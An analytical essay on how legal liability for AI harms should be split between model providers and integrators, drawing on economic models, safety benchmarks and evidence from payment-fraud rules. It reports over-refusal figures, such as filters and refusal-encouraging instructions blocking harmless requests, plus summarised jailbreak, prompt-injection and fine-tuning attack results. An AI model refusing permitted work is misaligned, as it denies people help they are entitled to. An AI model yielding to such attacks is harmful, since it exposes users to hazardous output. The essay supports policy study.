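Liability would work differently in the same simple game. Suppose there is no floor, but the integrator pays damages that fall by 0.2 for every unit of total safety. The integrator then adds 0.35 instead of 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the provider does, so the provider would still lose revenue by doing less and keeps its own contribution at 0.25. Total safety rises to 0.60. Damages of this kind cannot backfire as a floor can, because they set no threshold that the integrator must reach.

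Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates about which single company is best placed to prevent harm miss the point, because a rule for one company can change what the other does. This is a fair objection to simply looking for the least-cost avoider, and it is strongest when both companies' work is needed, as with the leaked passports.

### Competing integrators and negotiated fees

A provider's integrators often compete with each other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a game around this and illustrates it with travel agencies whose chatbots may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much further safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. The profits are:

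- Provider: access fees − cost of running the model − its own safety investment
- Integrator: sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − its own safety investment

In the basic version, only the integrators bear the losses from accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. An integrator's production and accident costs per unit sold are *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*, where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider has and *k* is the amount the integrator has. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data is less useful for any particular product. The parameter *b* measures the accident costs that training can reduce, *β* determines how quickly training reduces them, and *a* covers all other costs. Tsoy takes this form from research on how models improve with more data, where each new batch removes fewer errors than the one before.

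Because of these diminishing returns, each integrator has a target and adds only enough to reach it. If the target is 100 and the provider's training is worth 60 to the integrator, the integrator adds 40. It would add 50 if the provider's training were worth only 50, and nothing if that training were worth more than 100.

The provider tends to do less training than would maximise the industry's total profit. Its training saves every integrator from paying for the same thing separately, but the provider recovers only part of that saving through its fees. With a subscription fee, the share it recovers equals its bargaining power. If its bargaining power and *ρ* are both one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise total profit, as long as the integrators would still add some training of their own.

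In that situation the products are no less safe, because the integrators train up to their target anyway. The loss is wasted money, as ten travel agencies each pay for much the same training. Safety suffers only when the best level of training for the provider is above the integrators' target.

Integrators tend to do more to prevent accidents than would maximise industry profit. An integrator with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, who lose what it gains. Integrators can also do more than is best for companies and consumers together. In Tsoy's formula, this happens if *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* is greater than 2, where *m* is the number of integrators and *γ* measures, from 0 to 1, how interchangeable their products are. If *γ* is 0.8, it happens with three or more integrators.

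That calculation ignores harm to consumers that no fine covers. Tsoy finds that including this harm can justify either more or less safety spending. It can justify less because training lowers costs, which increases sales and therefore the number of accidents that training cannot prevent.

Tsoy also adds safety floors to the model. A floor on the finished product changes nothing if it is below the integrators' target. If it is higher, the integrators train up to it, and the provider does at least as much as before. Such a floor therefore can't backfire by reducing safety. A floor on the provider can't reduce total safety either, but it may not increase it. For example, if the rule makes the provider raise its contribution from 60 to 80, the integrators cut theirs from 40 to 20 and the total stays at 100. The rule can still save money, because it replaces training that every integrator would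 have bought separately. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, by contrast, all of the provider's extra work ends up in the product.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce floors perfectly and warns that very strict floors could drive the provider out or stop integrators from using AI. The game also leaves out catastrophic harm and treats the integrators as identical.

### Why only one game backfires

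Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues using a stylised cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas point more exactly to two differences, either of which would be enough to prevent backfiring.

The models differ partly in how the integrator reacts when the provider does less. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, the integrator adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider does. Without a safety floor, a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue, which gives it a reason to keep working. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the integrator to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, integrators make up the shortfall even without a floor because they have their own safety target, so a floor below that target gives the provider no guarantee it didn't already have.

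The models also differ in who pays for filling the gap. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider takes a share of revenue that does not shrink when the integrator has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's game, the two sides negotiate the fee after the provider has finished training the model. They bargain over what the integrator gains from the model after paying for its own safety work, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers receives lower fees. If the provider in the simple game received half of what remained after the integrator's safety spending, the floor of 0.49 would no longer make doing nothing the more profitable choice. The provider would earn 0.188 from its usual effort and 0.125 from doing nothing.

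Bargaining alone does not protect safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, companies bargain over how to split revenue before either has invested, and safety floors can still backfire. In Tsoy's game, a fee protects safety by falling when the provider has done less.

Real contracts probably include both types. A small integrator that pays a published price per token gets no discount for building extra filters, and its provider is in much the same position as the provider in Laufer and colleagues' game. A bank that tests a new model and then negotiates a price is closer to Tsoy's game. The risk that a safety floor backfires should therefore be greatest when it applies to small integrators, is slightly below the safety their products already achieve, and gives them credit for the provider's work. A regulator that knows how safe the products are can avoid this risk by setting the floor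 higher, although one floor for many industries may be strict in some and weak in others.

### When the provider pays for accidents

Tsoy also finds that the effect of making the provider liable depends on whether the law shifts an existing cost to the provider or creates a new one.

Suppose the integrators currently pay €10 in accident costs for every thousand conversations, and a new law makes the provider pay €6 of that. The provider raises its fee by €6, which cancels out the €6 the integrators save on accidents. The provider and the integrators invest as much in safety and earn the same profits as they did before the law.

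This is Coase's result in a new setting, and it depends on a similar condition, that the companies can agree on precautions. In this version of the game, the provider and each integrator negotiate over the integrator's safety training as well as the fee. Tsoy makes this change because a liable provider would want to ensure that its customers do some minimum amount of safety work. The provider and the travel agency in the previous section could not make such an agreement. If a provider cannot check what its integrators do, there is no reason to expect the division of liability to make so little difference, for better or worse.

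New liability can change investment. An example would be damages for harm that nobody pays for today. The companies' incentive to invest then depends on this product:

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ)

The 1 is the highest price any customer would pay, and *w* is the cost of running the model. *a*ₚ is the part of the provider's new accident costs that training cannot remove, and *b*ₚ measures the part that training can reduce. The first bracket is roughly the profit margin, and liability for unpreventable accidents shrinks it. A smaller margin means fewer sales, which makes it less worthwhile to make each one safer. The second bracket is what the companies can save through safety training, and new liability increases it.

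The incentive doubles if the new liability doubles the second bracket and leaves the first unchanged, but it falls below its original level if the liability also cuts the margin by more than half. By this reasoning, provider liability raises investment when it covers mainly harm that training can prevent. However, the argument is only about safety spending, and leaves out victims' claim to compensation and the effect of prices on how much customers use the product.

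### A professional who can check the answer

Before they negotiate, Tsoy's integrators know how much safety training the provider has done. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study what happens when the buyer cannot see this. Their model has an AI developer and a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, whose clients may suffer if the AI hallucinates (gives a plausible but false answer).

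The developer first invests in accuracy, which only it can observe, and sets a price. The professional then decides whether to buy the system. If she does, the system recommends either a safe course, such as an established drug, or a risky one, such as surgery. She can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*, and then chooses what to do. De Chiara and colleagues compare two liability rules for harm that results when she follows a recommendation to take the risky course. The game has no safety floors.

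If the professional is liable, she bears the full consequences of her decision, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, which is when the system is moderately reliable. She doesn't check a very unreliable system, because she would choose the safe course whatever it recommended, and she follows a very reliable one without checking. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because the professional can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it, and the developer owes nothing when the system is wrong. In Hay and Spier's game, by contrast, buyers could see how safe each product was.

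If the developer is liable, it invests until one more unit of accuracy costs as much as it saves in damages. Let *q* be the probability that the risky course would cause harm, and *H* the size of that harm. A hallucinating system recommends the risky course half of the time, so the saving per unit of accuracy is:

- *qH*/2 if the professional follows the recommendation without checking
- (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if she checks it

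Suppose *q* is 40%, the harm is €100,000, and checking catches 60% of hallucinations. Raising accuracy by one percentage point saves the developer €200 per case if the professional doesn't check and €80 if she does. Her checks partly replace the developer's work, because the developer doesn't pay for hallucinations she catches. When people get better at checking AI output, the AI can therefore become less accurate, and De Chiara and colleagues find that this can be inefficient.

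Developer liability also changes how the professional behaves. If she cares little about her reputation, she never checks the AI and follows every recommendation to take the risky course. If she cares a lot, the effects are less predictable. She may check a system that is too unreliable to be worth checking, since she now faces only part of the possible loss. Or she may avoid the AI altogether, even though someone else would pay the damages, because she knows she would have too little reason to check it and fears that an unchecked error would damage her reputation.

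Neither developer liability nor professional liability achieves both accuracy and proper checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only if liability makes her check and her checks are essential. Once the baseline technology is accurate enough, checking adds little and the developer should be liable, because developer liability makes the system even more accurate. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves. During that transition, a moderate improvement in accuracy can lead professionals to stop checking while their checks are still useful.

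They also consider a conditional rule under which the professional is liable unless she checked, in which case the developer pays. This resembles the rule in the previous section under which the provider pays for a leak unless the agency was careless. The conditional rule leaves even fewer situations in which the professional alone should be liable, mainly those in which her reputation has little effect on her choices. A court would have to be able to establish whether she checked, which is easier if the software records it.

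An integrator resembles this professional in some ways. It stands between the model and the person harmed, decides what to do with each output, and cannot inspect the provider's training. The resemblance is closest where the integrator employs people to review individual answers, like the agency employee who approves outgoing e-mails or the qualified reviewer that Anthropic requires for medical and credit decisions. The warning that provider liability may weaken review applies directly to such products.

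The analogy is weaker for an automated product. A doctor judges one recommendation at a time, while an integrator can run thousands of test questions on several providers' models before choosing one. The integrator may not see how much a provider has invested, but it can measure much of the resulting accuracy. A liable integrator that can do this will pay more for a more accurate model, which gives the provider a reason to invest even though it owes nothing itself. The finding that user liability produces no investment in accuracy is too pessimistic for large integrators with good tests, and more plausible for small ones that choose a model by its name. Many products also involve three parties, as when a law firm uses a research tool that another company built on a provider's model. The game does not cover how to divide the loss among them.

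De Chiara and colleagues assign the whole loss to one side or the other, while Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Inattention and Liability Rules*, let the law divide it. In their model, the manufacturer sets a price and invests in the AI's autonomy, meaning the range of situations it can handle without a person. Users decide whether to buy the AI and must step in when it reaches its limits. Their attention lapses, which makes their interventions less effective, and only some users realise this about themselves. Where the AI outperforms people, making the manufacturer bear more of the liability can correct underinvestment in autonomy, but it may also slow adoption.

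The split can matter here, though it made no difference in Tsoy's game, partly because users are mistaken about themselves. A company that moves €6 of accident costs to its provider knows it has saved €6 and accepts a fee €6 higher. A user who believes she never loses concentration expects few accidents, so she places little value on being relieved of liability for them. She may refuse the higher price and do without a system that is safer than she is.

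## Tests that separate the model's share from the product's

In the travel example, agency liability beat provider liability only because of the invented figures. If the provider's training had cost 10 a year instead of 22, the ranking would have reversed. Experiments can partly establish what each company's precautions cost and prevent. Researchers can keep a model fixed and change the instructions and filters around it to see what an integrator can achieve alone. They can also keep the product fixed and change the model, its training or the provider's filters.

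### One model, different instructions and filters

The simplest precaution for an integrator is to write its rules into the chatbot's instructions. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such rules, using eight invented organisations, each with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The healthcare company's chatbot, for example, was allowed to help people find a clinic but not to diagnose them. Seven models received 5,920 questions. They handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plain permitted questions correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden ones. When the wording disguised a forbidden request, they refused between 3% and 20%.

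Choi and colleagues also tried three remedies an integrator could apply without the provider's help. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude Sonnet 4 handled correctly. The other four models in this comparison showed a broadly similar pattern.

| Precaution | Permitted, plain | Permitted, but sounds forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 98 | 93 | 22 | 20 |
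| Firmer instructions | 99 | 92 | 23 | 20 |
| Instructions with eight examples | 98 | 87 | 28 | 34 |
| Separate filter | 93 | 37 | 97 | 61 |

Firmer wording had almost no effect. The filter, a small model that screens each question first, stopped nearly all the plain violations, but it also blocked most of the permitted questions that sounded forbidden. In one such question, someone whose colleague had collapsed with chest pain asked which entrance the ambulance should use.

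The filter's value depends on what customers ask. Suppose the travel agency receives 1,000 questions a day: 950 plainly permitted, 30 permitted but forbidden-sounding, and 20 plainly forbidden. At the rates in the table, the filter would prevent about 15 forbidden answers a day and fail about 64 more customers with legitimate questions. It is worthwhile only if a forbidden answer does more than four times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, which is likely for a wrong medicine dose but unlikely for a remark about a competitor.

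These failure rates should be discounted somewhat. Only an explicit refusal counted as a success, so some of the failures may have been harmless. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Still, *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) found errors in 33.1% of cases when it tested 30 invented companies with requests that involved several rules at once.

Instructions can also make a chatbot refuse too much. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model without added safeguards refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The refusal rate rose to 26% with a separate filter model and to 39% with an instruction that encouraged refusal, although that instruction blocked nothing harmful.

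Checking a model's actions before they are carried out seems to work better than adding safety instructions. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 580 tasks in areas such as customer service, e-mail and finance. A task counted as successful only if both the answer and the actions were right. Just under a third of the tasks included a complication such as an error message, missing data or a planted instruction. Extra safety instructions changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. Naik and colleagues then had a second model examine each proposed action before the software executed it, and send faulty ones back for correction. This raised every model's score, by between 2.8 and 7.7 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 failed tasks and caused failures in only 2 of the 429 that had succeeded.

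An integrator can add such checks itself, but each one takes time and money because it requires extra calls to a second model. It can also give the agent less to do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 on tasks with one available tool and 62.3 on tasks with seven, although the tasks with more tools may also have been harder in other ways. Most of the team works for Vectara, which sells one of the three software frameworks in the study, but the checks ran on another company's framework.

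Integrators may find it hard to replace a written rule with a setting that enforces it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that software developers had written as instructions to a coding agent. Only 4.4% of these rules had a matching built-in control. For the rest, the developers had to rely on the model to follow the rule or build their own control.

### One product, different models

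Naik and colleagues also ran the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, on all three frameworks (ready-made software for connecting a model to tools). A model's average score changed by less than 4 points between frameworks, while average scores within a framework differed by up to 12 points between models.

Other tests found much larger gaps. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had models operate a phone in 214 cases across 37 apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved safely in 79.9% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 in 74.3%, Kimi 2.5 in 35.5%, and GELab-Zero 4B, a small model, in 1.4%.

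These differences come from the providers' training, but the integrator picks the model and needs test results to pick well. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models in ten fixed application settings, using attacks drawn from 194,331 crowdsourced attempts. Stronger reasoning improved security, but size made no consistent difference, so size is a poor guide for choosing a model. Without such tests, even a liable integrator could not tell which model is worth paying more for.

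A safer choice doesn't have to mean more refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models 844 biological sequence records to screen for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless records. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless records. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins or harmless records. A laboratory that switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 would avoid most of the needless refusals without building anything.

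Some of the measured gap between models depends on which model runs the audit. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with mental-health problems and gave higher scores to more concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in an audit run by another Anthropic model, scoring 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When an OpenAI model repeated the audit, Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

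### Before and after fine-tuning

Safety training by the provider can greatly reduce harmful answers. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 2 without such training gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests. Training on about 7,700 safety examples reduced this to 3.3%.

An integrator can accidentally weaken a model's protection against harmful requests by fine-tuning it. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and a Mistral model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data for mathematics, sentiment analysis and programming. The increase was larger when the data included some harmful examples.

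It is less clear which company could prevent this more cheaply. The integrator chooses the data but may be unable to detect the danger. Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety can pass filters that catch openly harmful ones, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* traces part of the damage to similarity between the integrator's data and the provider's safety examples, which an integrator normally can't inspect. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning has both sets and could compare them. It could also change the training method, a kind of remedy that *Unforgotten Safety* tests. If the provider has published the model's weights, only the integrator can take these steps.

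Either company could test the model again after fine-tuning. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent, so passing once is weak evidence that the model is safe. Much of the evidence comes from small open models such as Llama 2, released in 2023, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in the best hosted models of 2026. In October 2026, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) was still investigating when harmless fine-tuning leads a model to comply with harmful requests.

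### Provider filters on and off

The provider can also keep the model fixed and switch its own filters on or off. The best-documented comparison is of Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a 2025 test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026). They raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

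Within a year, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version of the filters that needs 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor. Its first stage reads the model's internal activity while the model writes, which takes almost no extra computing, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that needs more. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged one query in 2,000 for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system.

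An integrator could not match this at a similar price. Only a company that runs the model can read its internal activity, and few small integrators could pay for a year of one person's testing. For jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, the hosting provider therefore looks like the least-cost avoider. Cunningham and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the company acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

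The low refusal rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or nerve agents. Specialists may encounter far more refusals. Anthropic can widen a filter's safety margin, which blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model sold with two sets of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and its wide margin in cybersecurity blocks some harmless work. Vetted customers can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards in certain fields. Vetting costs money, but it lets the provider set different margins for biologists and travel agencies.

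Delay is another problem. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning-based check in parallel with the conversation so that users don't have to wait for it. A harmful answer may then reach the user before the check has finished.

### Does one provider fix protect every product?

One argument for making the model provider pay is that a single fix by the provider protects every product built on the model. This argument fits weapons-related jailbreaks well, because the answer they produce would be equally dangerous in a travel chatbot and a homework helper, and a provider that hosts the model can screen both.

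It also fits prompt injection, though less completely. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later models did much better on other tests. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Integrators that switched to Opus 5 could benefit from its greater resistance without training the model themselves.

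But the integrator's choice of setting also matters. Opus 4.6, which was so vulnerable when it controlled a screen, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. An integrator can avoid that risk by leaving out screen control if the product does not need it.

A provider's fix protects other companies' products only if it changes something they also use, such as the model itself. When Anthropic found problems with Claude Mythos 5, including with child safety, it largely addressed them by changing the instructions of claude.ai, its own chat product, and left changes to the model's training for future releases. Other companies' products do not inherit those instructions. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no instructions. The security company NeuralTrust writes that Anthropic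 advises API developers to add comparable safeguards themselves.

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four providers on an account of an injury after a fight, collecting 30 responses per model through each of the API, the text app and the voice app. All 120 API responses advised medical care, but none included a question about whether the user was safe. In the text apps, the number that included this question ranged from 0 to 28 out of 30, depending on the model. In the voice apps, only 81 of 120 responses advised medical care. The product layer may not explain the whole gap, because the API and the apps ran different versions of the models. The study also used only one story.

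The same filter can behave differently in two products. When *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to users' questions, as many business chatbots do, the verdicts of filters on incoming messages changed in about 14% of cases. A provider would have to test its filter with many kinds of documents before promising the same protection to everyone.

### Does only the integrator know what is harmful?

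The corresponding argument for making the integrator pay is that only the integrator knows which answers are harmful in its setting. This is largely true of the integrator's own rules and facts. For example, a carmaker may forbid its chatbot to compare carmakers, though a general chatbot may do so, and no model provider can guess an integrator's cancellation terms for this year.

But the models in *Compass* broke organisations' rules even though those rules were in their instructions. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the rules of seven organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company. The model had refused none of the disguised forbidden requests before this training and refused 60% to 62% afterwards, with little loss on permitted ones. This suggests a provider could train its models once to respect prohibitions, for all its customers, while each integrator supplies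 its own list. Making either company pay for everything would then leave the other with little reason to do its part, as in the passport example.

The integrator's knowledge does not have to remain private either. *Compass* and *Beyond Single-Policy* both generate test questions automatically from an organisation's written rules. A provider, an insurer or an outside auditor with a copy of the rules could run the same tests, but would still depend on the integrator to keep the list of rules complete and up to date.

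The argument is weaker when an answer would be dangerous in almost any product. A provider can know without seeing the product that its model should not help make a nerve agent, or that someone with a head injury may need a doctor. Products for an unsuitable audience fall in between, because the provider can train a model to treat children carefully but often can't tell who is a child.

### From test scores to real losses

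These failure rates don't measure how often people come to harm. More than half of the questions in *Compass* were forbidden ones, a much larger share than a travel agency would normally get. Anthropic's figure of one flagged query in 2,000 comes from real traffic, but it counts only what the filter caught and leaves out the harmful requests it missed.

The products people use may also differ from the ones researchers test. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that the results do not reliably predict how chat products built on the same models behave. Providers also change models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a score can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

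Failure rates don't measure harm, since a bad answer can be harmless and even a rare one can be ruinous. Lee and colleagues measured whether models recommended medical care, not whether anyone went to a doctor. *Compass* gives a forbidden remark about a rival the same weight as a forbidden diagnosis. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, which leaves little basis for converting failure rates into money.

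The experiments also don't show whether companies would pay for these precautions, because the researchers installed the filters and paid for the extra computing themselves. The results show only what a precaution can do once it is in place. None of the studies changed who pays when a product misbehaves and then measured how companies responded.

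## What happened when payment fraud losses were moved

Unlike those experiments, payment fraud provides real cases in which the rules on who pays differed or changed, and companies chose their own precautions. As with AI misbehaviour, more than one party could often have prevented the loss. The oldest comparison is between American and British banks, which treated customers very differently when they disputed a cash withdrawal.

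### Cash machines in America and Britain

Dorothy Judd, an American customer of Citibank, denied making several withdrawals that the bank had charged to her account. Citibank replied that its system could not be wrong. The judge ruled against the bank because no customer could have disproved such a claim, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating. British courts and regulators demanded less of banks. When British customers complained, their banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card.

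Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, report that British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. They attribute this to moral hazard, the carelessness of people who expect someone else to bear the cost. Bank employees knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they stopped being careful. Anderson and Moore see the same problem in many computer systems, which are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. They say liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

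British banks had less liability for fraud than American banks but spent more on security. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, found that British banks protected customers' PINs with special hardware, while most American banks used software. He concluded that British banks wanted the hardware as evidence when they fought customers' claims. American banks had to pay most claims anyway, so the hardware could benefit them only by preventing fraud, and most thought it would prevent too little to justify the price. Spending on safety can therefore be a poor guide to how safe a product is. An AI company might likewise pay for an audit mainly to look good in court.

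*Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes a similar pattern in American hospitals. Many state laws require organisations to tell people when their data has leaked, but make an exception for encrypted data. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with disk encryption lost data more often, apparently because the encryption made employees careless.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) provides the best evidence of carelessness at banks, in a set of individual cases. A clerk at a British bank issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. Elsewhere, thieves watched people type their PINs, then copied the account numbers from discarded receipts. A technician had used the same method in New York several years earlier, and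 the bank there sent large numbers of security staff to the area until it caught him. The British bank most affected kept printing full account numbers until mid-1992, when Anderson demonstrated the fraud on television.

The evidence for this comparison is much weaker than its fame suggests. Anderson and Moore support it with a single reference and no figures. Anderson collected his cases while advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks, and his sources included former bank employees, criminals and victims. His evidence that British banks spent more covers one type of equipment, not whole security budgets. He also wrote in 1993 that the American rule encouraged the development of encryption and video surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that liable banks spent less.

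Countries also differed in ways other than liability. Anderson thought Italy, not Britain, had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of the money passing through its cash machines. He blamed fake machines that recorded customers' details, and real ones that were not connected to the banks' computers. It can also be hard to tell who bears fraud losses in practice. Becker, Hutchings and colleagues examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries in *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* and found that most had terms too vague to understand.

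British bankers were wrong to predict that a duty to refund would bring a huge number of false claims. Such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

### Britain's refund rule

Much better data exist for a rule that Britain introduced in October 2024 to cover authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send money, perhaps by posing as their bank or selling goods that do not exist. British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023.

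Each scam involves at least two payment firms, usually banks. The sending firm holds the victim's account and can warn her or delay the payment. The receiving firm holds the account the money goes to, which often belongs to a "mule", someone who passes on stolen money for criminals. The receiving firm can refuse to open suspicious accounts, or freeze the money when it arrives.

Before the rule, only the sending firm had much reason to act. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code in 2019 under which they refunded their own customers, and in 2023 they returned 68% of the money lost. Most firms outside the code returned far less, 17% on average. Receiving firms generally paid nothing. Moore and Anderson had noticed a similar gap years earlier. Banks got websites that impersonated them removed within hours, while websites that recruited mules stayed up for two weeks on average. The mule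 often bore the loss, so the banks had little reason to pursue the recruiters.

The new rule made refunds compulsory, up to £85,000 per claim, and split the cost equally between the two firms. The table shows who bears the loss from a £10,000 scam, assuming code members refunded in full and other firms refunded nothing.

| Who pays | Before, sending firm in the code | Before, sending firm outside the code | Since October 2024 |
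|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm | £10,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Receiving firm | £0 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Customer | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |

The customer deals only with her own bank, which must alert the receiving firm within two hours and normally refund her within five business days, though it can pause that deadline to investigate. The bank then collects half of the refund from the receiving firm. The bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse to pay if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about goods and services.

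### The first year

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examines the rule's first twelve months. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned the evaluation. Frontier obtained monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of the market and compared the first year with April to December 2023, before the regulator published the final details. After adjusting for a peak every summer, it found that losses had fallen by about 21%, which is £6.1 million a month or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

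Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year, of which £31–42 million went on preventing fraud and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. Their total refund bill did not change, because losses fell while the share they refunded rose. The fall in losses exceeded the extra spending by £17–29 million a year, so the combined cost of precautions and losses, which is the economists' test, went down. The firms paid more, however, and the benefit went to their customers.

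Receiving firms had the clearest new incentive. One large bank that had belonged to the code told Frontier Economics that the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments. But the bank had introduced a new system for monitoring incoming payments, which its staff said the equal split had made easier to justify internally. A firm outside the code had expected refunds to cost it £15–20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm began holding suspicious payments until someone had checked them. It called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment" and later reported losses about 50% below its forecast.

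Fraud also fell most at the firms where it had been worst. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud in 2023 reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. This pattern is consistent with liability making firms act, because those with the most fraud had the most to lose. But they also had the most room to improve, and some had immature controls and might have been catching up anyway. A firm that has an unusually bad nine months will also often do better afterwards without changing anything.

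From October 2023, the regulator also published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups, partly so that customers could compare the groups. Frontier found little sign that this changed what firms invested. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but most people Frontier interviewed mentioned them only when asked. The worst performers did not clearly lose more customers, either. A few smaller firms did worry about their reputation or about attracting a regulator's attention.

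Publicity has worked somewhat better elsewhere. Moore and Anderson cite a study of US laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, which found that identity theft fell by an average of 6.1% after states adopted them. These laws warn people whose data has leaked so that they can protect themselves, while a published league table of banks does less to help someone about to send money to a fraudster.

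### Did the sending firms relax?

If sharing a loss weakens care, as theory predicts, former members of the code should now be less careful. A bank that used to refund a £10,000 scam in full now gets £5,000 back from the receiving firm, so blocking the payment saves it only half as much. Frontier recognised from the start that the rule might weaken these firms' incentives.

There is little sign that former members of the code relaxed their efforts to prevent fraud. They told Frontier that they had continued their existing plans for outgoing payments, and one said that the rule had sped up some improvements. The loss figures are less reassuring. For the five firms with the lowest rates of outgoing fraud in 2023, changes in these figures ranged from a fall of 36% to a rise of 64%. A rise could mean that a firm had relaxed, but fraudsters may also have switched to its customers, and low rates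 can swing widely by chance. Some firms with low rates had never belonged to the code, so these figures cannot show whether former members relaxed.

Sending firms had other reasons to keep preventing fraud. They said they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust, and that investigating scams afterwards was expensive. Before the rule, code members tended to have lower rates of incoming fraud than other firms, even though they didn't pay for those losses. Sending firms had already bought their monitoring systems, and having to pay half of each loss may well be enough to justify running them. If the smaller share does weaken their efforts, the effect will probably appear when these systems need replacing, which one year of data would miss.

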